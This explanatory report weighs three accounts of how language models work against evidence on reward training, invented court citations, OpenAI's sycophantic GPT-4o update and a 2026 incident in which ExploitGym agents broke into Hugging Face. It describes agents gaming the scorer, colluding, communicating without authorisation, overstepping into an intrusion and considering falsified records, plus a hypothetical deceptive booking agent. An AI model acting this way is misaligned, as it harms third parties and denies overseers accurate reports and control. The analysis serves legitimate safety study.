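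These findings conflict less than they seem to, because no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. A model with a 1.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about one time in 20. This applies both to a base model that never solves a problem and to a reward-trained model that seems to have lost the ability to solve one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct solution.

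A more useful question is how unlikely a solution can be before reward training can no longer find it. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a solution on each attempt, training will probably find and reward it within a few thousand attempts, but if the chance is one in a billion, it won't unless training begins with easier problems. A well-chosen order of problems can help because a model that has become good at the easy ones may write solutions to harder ones that it would hardly ever have written before.

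### From single answers to agents

Differences in the probability of each action compound over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct actions in a row, and the base model takes each one with a probability of 2%. The chance that it completes the task is $0.02^{20}$, or about one in $10^{34}$, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If reward training raises each probability to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. For a user, completing the task is then a new ability, even though each action was already plausible under the base model.

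Reward training can therefore create new behaviour overall even if it only selects among steps the model could already produce. If it mainly selects, the navigation view still applies to agents. An agent is still continuing a story, and developers could learn a lot about what it might do by sampling from the base model and studying the characters it can write. The experiments on o3-mini support this, since even a reward for wrong answers brought out a familiar kind of villain. If reward training creates new behaviour, the navigation view describes only where the agent started, and developers need to study which behaviour the reward reinforces. Kempt and Lavie (2026) lean toward this second possibility in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, arguing that the description of language models as parrots no longer fits reasoning models.

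For short problems and small models, the evidence favours selection, but results on longer training mean it is not conclusive. There is much less evidence about agents. Yue and colleagues tested single answers to mathematics and programming questions, and they suggest that an agent's repeated exchanges with its surroundings might produce something new. Their models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so we can't infer from their results whether OpenAI's agents had to learn anything new to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

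A booking agent might earn a reward whenever a passenger gets a seat on the ferry. Someone who sampled from the base model for an afternoon would probably see a message that exaggerates a medical need, a request to cancel somebody else's reservation, and a polite apology that the boat is full. They would be much less likely to see the agent cancel a stranger's reservation, claim the seat on medical grounds and then report that the ferry had a free place all along. If that sequence earns the reward and the apology doesn't, training will make the sequence more likely each time the agent happens to produce it.

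## Failures in real use, and what people expected

The ferry-booking agent is imaginary, but language models have also failed in public, in ways that no researcher designed. These failures are hard to use as evidence, because any view can seem to have predicted an event afterwards. It helps to ask what someone who held the view would have predicted beforehand, and whether a different outcome would have counted against it.

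### Invented court cases

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing the dismissal of their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca, because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. The brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with quotations. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the mistake instead of correcting it.

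This account of *Mata v. Avianca* comes from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI made up, so the total leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it either, because the number of filings written with AI help is unknown.

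The navigation view best explains the fake opinions. Once a brief has cited a case, the model continues the text as if that case exists, and it treats a request for the full opinion as the start of that opinion. It then has to supply a court, a date and reasoning that agree with the brief, which is what Bottou and Schölkopf mean by narrative necessity. The compression view leads us to expect typical details in place of rare ones, and the invented cases do look typical. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, sounds like an ordinary claim by a passenger. But an ordinary-sounding case would also fit a good story about aviation law, so the name doesn't help us choose between the two views. The network view leads us to expect only that ChatGPT would produce some answer.

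LawDistrict classified 3,609 documented errors in court filings and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). These shares depend on what people can catch. Anyone can look up the name of a case in a minute, but finding out that a real case doesn't support the argument means reading it, so wrong descriptions are probably more common than the figures suggest. The shares are therefore not a reliable measure of how many errors are inventions, which the navigation view might explain, and how many are distortions, which the compression view might explain.

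None of the three views covered what people would do with the output. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the Avianca case in 2023 and thought the publicity would deter lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) called this assumption naive. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in Charlotin's database that involve lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. Part of the jump may come from better searching, since Charlotin only started the database in April 2025, but the publicity clearly didn't solve the problem. About 60% of the US cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't afford a lawyer, and who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

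The numbers have recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first 54 days of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise somewhat, because he often finds decisions months after a court issues them. For example, the database grew by 729 cases between 17 May and 10 October, but at the quarterly rates above, only about 600 of those can date from that period.

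Even so, the fall is impressive if more lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, the number of errors per AI-assisted filing must have fallen faster than the number of cases, unless courts were catching fewer of them. We can't use the database to check whether newer models make fewer of these errors, because by Vaquill's count it names the tool in only 117 of the 587 US cases that involve lawyers.

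The navigation view is consistent with this improvement, since an assistant that searches a case-law collection has real cases in its context. But the view didn't predict a particular error rate, and anyone who took "confabulation is normal operation" to mean that the rate couldn't fall would have been wrong. Search doesn't eliminate hallucinations, either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

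Better models may also leave errors that are harder to spot. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to concede. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a tool that checks whether a cited case exists. This tool is a simple form of Bottou and Schölkopf's verification machine, and it would have caught the fake cases in the Avianca brief. It can't determine whether a real case supports the argument, let alone whether the argument is good for the client.

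### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

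Bottou and Schölkopf wrote in 2023 that chatbot users would find their vindications. The April update seems to fit that prediction, but it is much better evidence that post-training can make a model flatter people than that users bring flattery on themselves. The vindication mechanism works through what users write, and the model changed in April without users all starting to write differently at the same time. If the mechanism exists, it should also have been at work before the update and after its withdrawal.

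The update added a reward based on whether users had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on a response. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. As an invented example, suppose a user plans to spend his savings on a ferry to an uninhabited island. The main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' clicks gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks receive enough weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total reward.

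| Weight on users' clicks | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training still favours the frank reply at a weight of 20%, but favours the flattering one at 50%. Several small changes could each look harmless but together be enough to reverse the preference. This matches OpenAI's statement that every change had looked beneficial by itself. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't report an experiment that separated these causes.

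The compression view does not explain OpenAI's April 2025 update, because the new reward measured approval rather than how well the model predicted text. The update did not change the equations of the network view, but a developer could now use persona vectors to check for flattery before a release. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy when it shipped the update.

Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the new version had been trained partly to win users' approval, and we would expect a flattering model to do well in such a trial.

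In May 2026, Willison quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two subjects that stood out. The navigation view can explain this. When someone describes a quarrel, the model usually has only that person's account, and the most plausible continuation of a one-sided story often accepts it. But people may also especially like agreement on these subjects and reward it more. Conversation records can't separate these explanations, but giving a base model each partner's account of the same quarrel separately could.

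### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, to prove it had broken in. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some began exchanging messages on 8 July, and on 11 July hundreds of agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

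METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

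METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. According to METR, many of the agents had already cheated to get the data they needed or a way to work it out. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had solved the task. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

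Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The share would have been about 22% if stuck agents had been no more likely than others to join the discussion.

#### A story acted out?

Shanahan and colleagues warned that a model playing a role can do real harm. The attack seems to fit that warning, and parts of the record read like fiction. "We've found other agents!" wrote one agent on discovering the messages. Agents chose names for themselves and called the group a "swarm" or a "collective". A newcomer's context soon filled with requests and offers of help, and the most plausible next entry in such a log is another offer of help. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly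 joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized", but they went ahead anyway.

The mistake about the scorer also fits the navigation view. The agents' context described a stricter scorer, and they continued as if that description applied to the scorer they faced. But this is weak support, because a person who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake.

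The main difficulty for this explanation is that few science fiction plots resemble what the agents did. In the familiar stories, machines turn against people to save themselves or to seize power. Here, hundreds of agents broke into a company to find out how their test would be scored, and some put their own tasks at risk, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the rest. When agents considered falsifying the records of their work, the reasons they wrote down were about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people.

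Reward training explains that aim directly. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as the run went on, agents searched more often for hidden files and evaluation code and communicated more often without authorisation. Some of the cheating earned rewards, so training reinforced it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began when agents learned to work together on permitted tasks and then did the same on other tasks. Any story the model learned from its original training text was already there when reward training began, so it doesn't by itself explain why either behaviour increased.

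Training on rewards can explain why agents spent days on work that brought no reward, because it instils habits that can continue after they stop being useful. An agent that has often gained from persisting, and from finding out how a task is scored, may do both even when it already has the answer. The same habits also explain why impossible tasks were so dangerous. The agents rarely gave up, and some of those that reasoned for longest moved on to increasingly risky methods.

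Reward training explains the incident better than the idea that the agents were acting out a story. It best accounts for what the agents were after and why they kept going. The story explanation helps account for how they talked and why newcomers took on the group's goals so quickly. The two explanations can overlap, because a reward can strengthen a character, as in the o3-mini experiments.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same messages to the base model and to copies saved at several stages of reward training, then counting how many join the attack. If the base model joined as often as the finished model, the story would explain more of the behaviour. METR couldn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, because its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question. OpenAI's evidence shows the cheating and the rewards rising together in one run,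 but it doesn't include a comparison model trained on different rewards.

#### What the other views offered

The compression view didn't help people anticipate the attack. Thinking of a model as a blurry copy of the web may even have falsely reassured them, since people don't expect a copy of text to break into a company. The claim that a model is "just matrix multiplication" and so can't be dangerous was even more misleading.

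The network view's more useful claim, that long chains of reasoning have to pass through written text, was right. METR could investigate the agents' motives because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on other AI agents to read most of them. Those readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR says the readers were often unreliable and may have described the behaviour of the agents under investigation too charitably. Written reasoning is of little use as a safeguard unless someone reads it in time, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the last serious intrusion.

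One of the investigators wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. She studies such risks professionally, so we should be suspicious of any claim that one of the views predicted it. The attack was also a single, unusual incident. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, a large share of the tasks were impossible, and the great majority of the agents it launched never joined the attack. The incident shows that current agents can carry out such an attack, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they will.

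### How people picture these systems

The lawyers in the Avianca case had a mental model of ChatGPT, a picture of what it was, that didn't include the possibility that it might invent a case. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes a distinction between structural mental models, of how a system works, and functional ones, of how a person could use it. The three views in this report are mostly structural. A lawyer could know that a language model predicts tokens and still not draw the functional conclusion that every citation needs checking. The paper also cites research in which inaccurate or incomplete mental models led some people to rely on a system too much and others to distrust it without good reason.

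In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and colleagues asked members of the US public for metaphors for AI, because people often find it hard to describe their attitudes to a new technology. They treat each metaphor as a clue to what a person expects. Someone who calls AI a tool probably expects to control it, whereas someone who calls it a thief may be worried about losing a job. During the study, metaphors that made AI seem human-like and warm became more common, and those that made it seem competent became less common. People's metaphors were also linked to how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it.

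This link doesn't show that a warm metaphor makes people trust AI, because someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already like it. The change over time is ambiguous too. The products were also changing, and people might have described AI as warmer because developers had trained it to sound warmer. The study measures what people believe about AI, and models make up court cases whatever metaphor people use for them.

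*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) showed experimentally that a description can influence people's beliefs about a model's mind. Whether it also affects their behaviour is a separate question, because trust differs from reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice. For example, a local historian might say she doesn't trust chatbots but still copy a ferry captain's birth year from one into her book, while a colleague who trusts them might check the parish register out of habit.

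Researchers know more about how an answer's presentation affects people's reliance on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reviews experiments in which words that expressed uncertainty changed how much people relied on a model's answer. Access to sources could help people notice wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when they gave the answer little support. This may partly explain the failures in court. A citation normally shows that somebody has looked something up, so a brief full of citations looks reliable even if a model invented them all. These experiments varied the answers, not the description of the system that produced them, so they are only indirect evidence about whether calling a model a compressor or a storyteller would make anyone more careful.

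### Parrots and house-elves

The best-known critical image of language models is the "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. A parrot repeats and recombines sounds without understanding them, and "stochastic" refers to the probabilities that a model uses to choose its words. The image suited its purpose of warning people that fluent text needn't have any understanding behind it. People have since applied it to models very different from those in the paper. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that a bad mental model can lead people to make wrong predictions, end a discussion too early, or create needless disagreement.

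Kempt and Lavie think that the parrot comparison has itself become a risk. They distinguish what kind of thing a model is from how well it performs. Calling a model a parrot implies that its speech is fundamentally unlike human speech, which may be true, but people easily take it to mean that the model's speech is worse. Someone who knows little about the technology may then underestimate what models can do and take too few precautions. Kempt and Lavie add that the comparison might weaken public demand for regulation.

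The first part of this argument is plausible, and the Hugging Face incident illustrates it. A manager who thought of agents as parrots would have seen little reason to pay for better isolation. The part about regulation is a guess. Kempt and Lavie offer no data for it, and the effect could go the other way. People who think that a machine talks without understanding may be more eager to regulate its use in hospitals and courts. Someone could test this by describing the same system as a parrot to one random group and as a capable problem-solver to another, then asking both groups which rules they would support.

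The parrot image also has uses that its critics tend to overlook. It would have helped the lawyers in the Avianca case, because someone who thinks of a language model as a parrot would check its legal research before filing it. The same image can be a bad guide to other kinds of failure.

Human-like metaphors raise the opposite worry, that people will trust a system too much. *Metaphors as Scaffolds* (2026) describes interviews in which participants imagined Dobby, the loyal house-elf from the Harry Potter books, as their personal assistant and often came to trust him within minutes. One decided that Dobby was more like a roommate than a servant and could see everything the participant could see. Another was willing to tell him about problems too private to discuss with a real person. The interviewer then introduced a "House Elf Association" that collected data from the elves, and participants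 began to reconsider what Dobby should know. Because of the metaphor, they had judged an institution by the standards they would apply to a friend.

The mechanism behind this reaction seems likely to apply to real products. A user who thinks of an assistant as a loyal companion has less reason to ask who stores the conversation, or which rewards trained the assistant to be so agreeable. But the interviews involved an imaginary elf rather than a chatbot, and there were too few to show how common the reaction is.

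These two worries are compatible, because one is about a system's loyalty and the other is about its abilities. A person can believe that a chatbot is on her side and also that it isn't clever enough to do any damage. Cheng and colleagues found that the public's metaphors had shifted towards more warmth and less competence, which fits this combination. Their results don't show that the same people hold both beliefs, since the two changes could come from different groups. Anyone who does hold both will probably tell the system too much and see little need for limits on what it can do.
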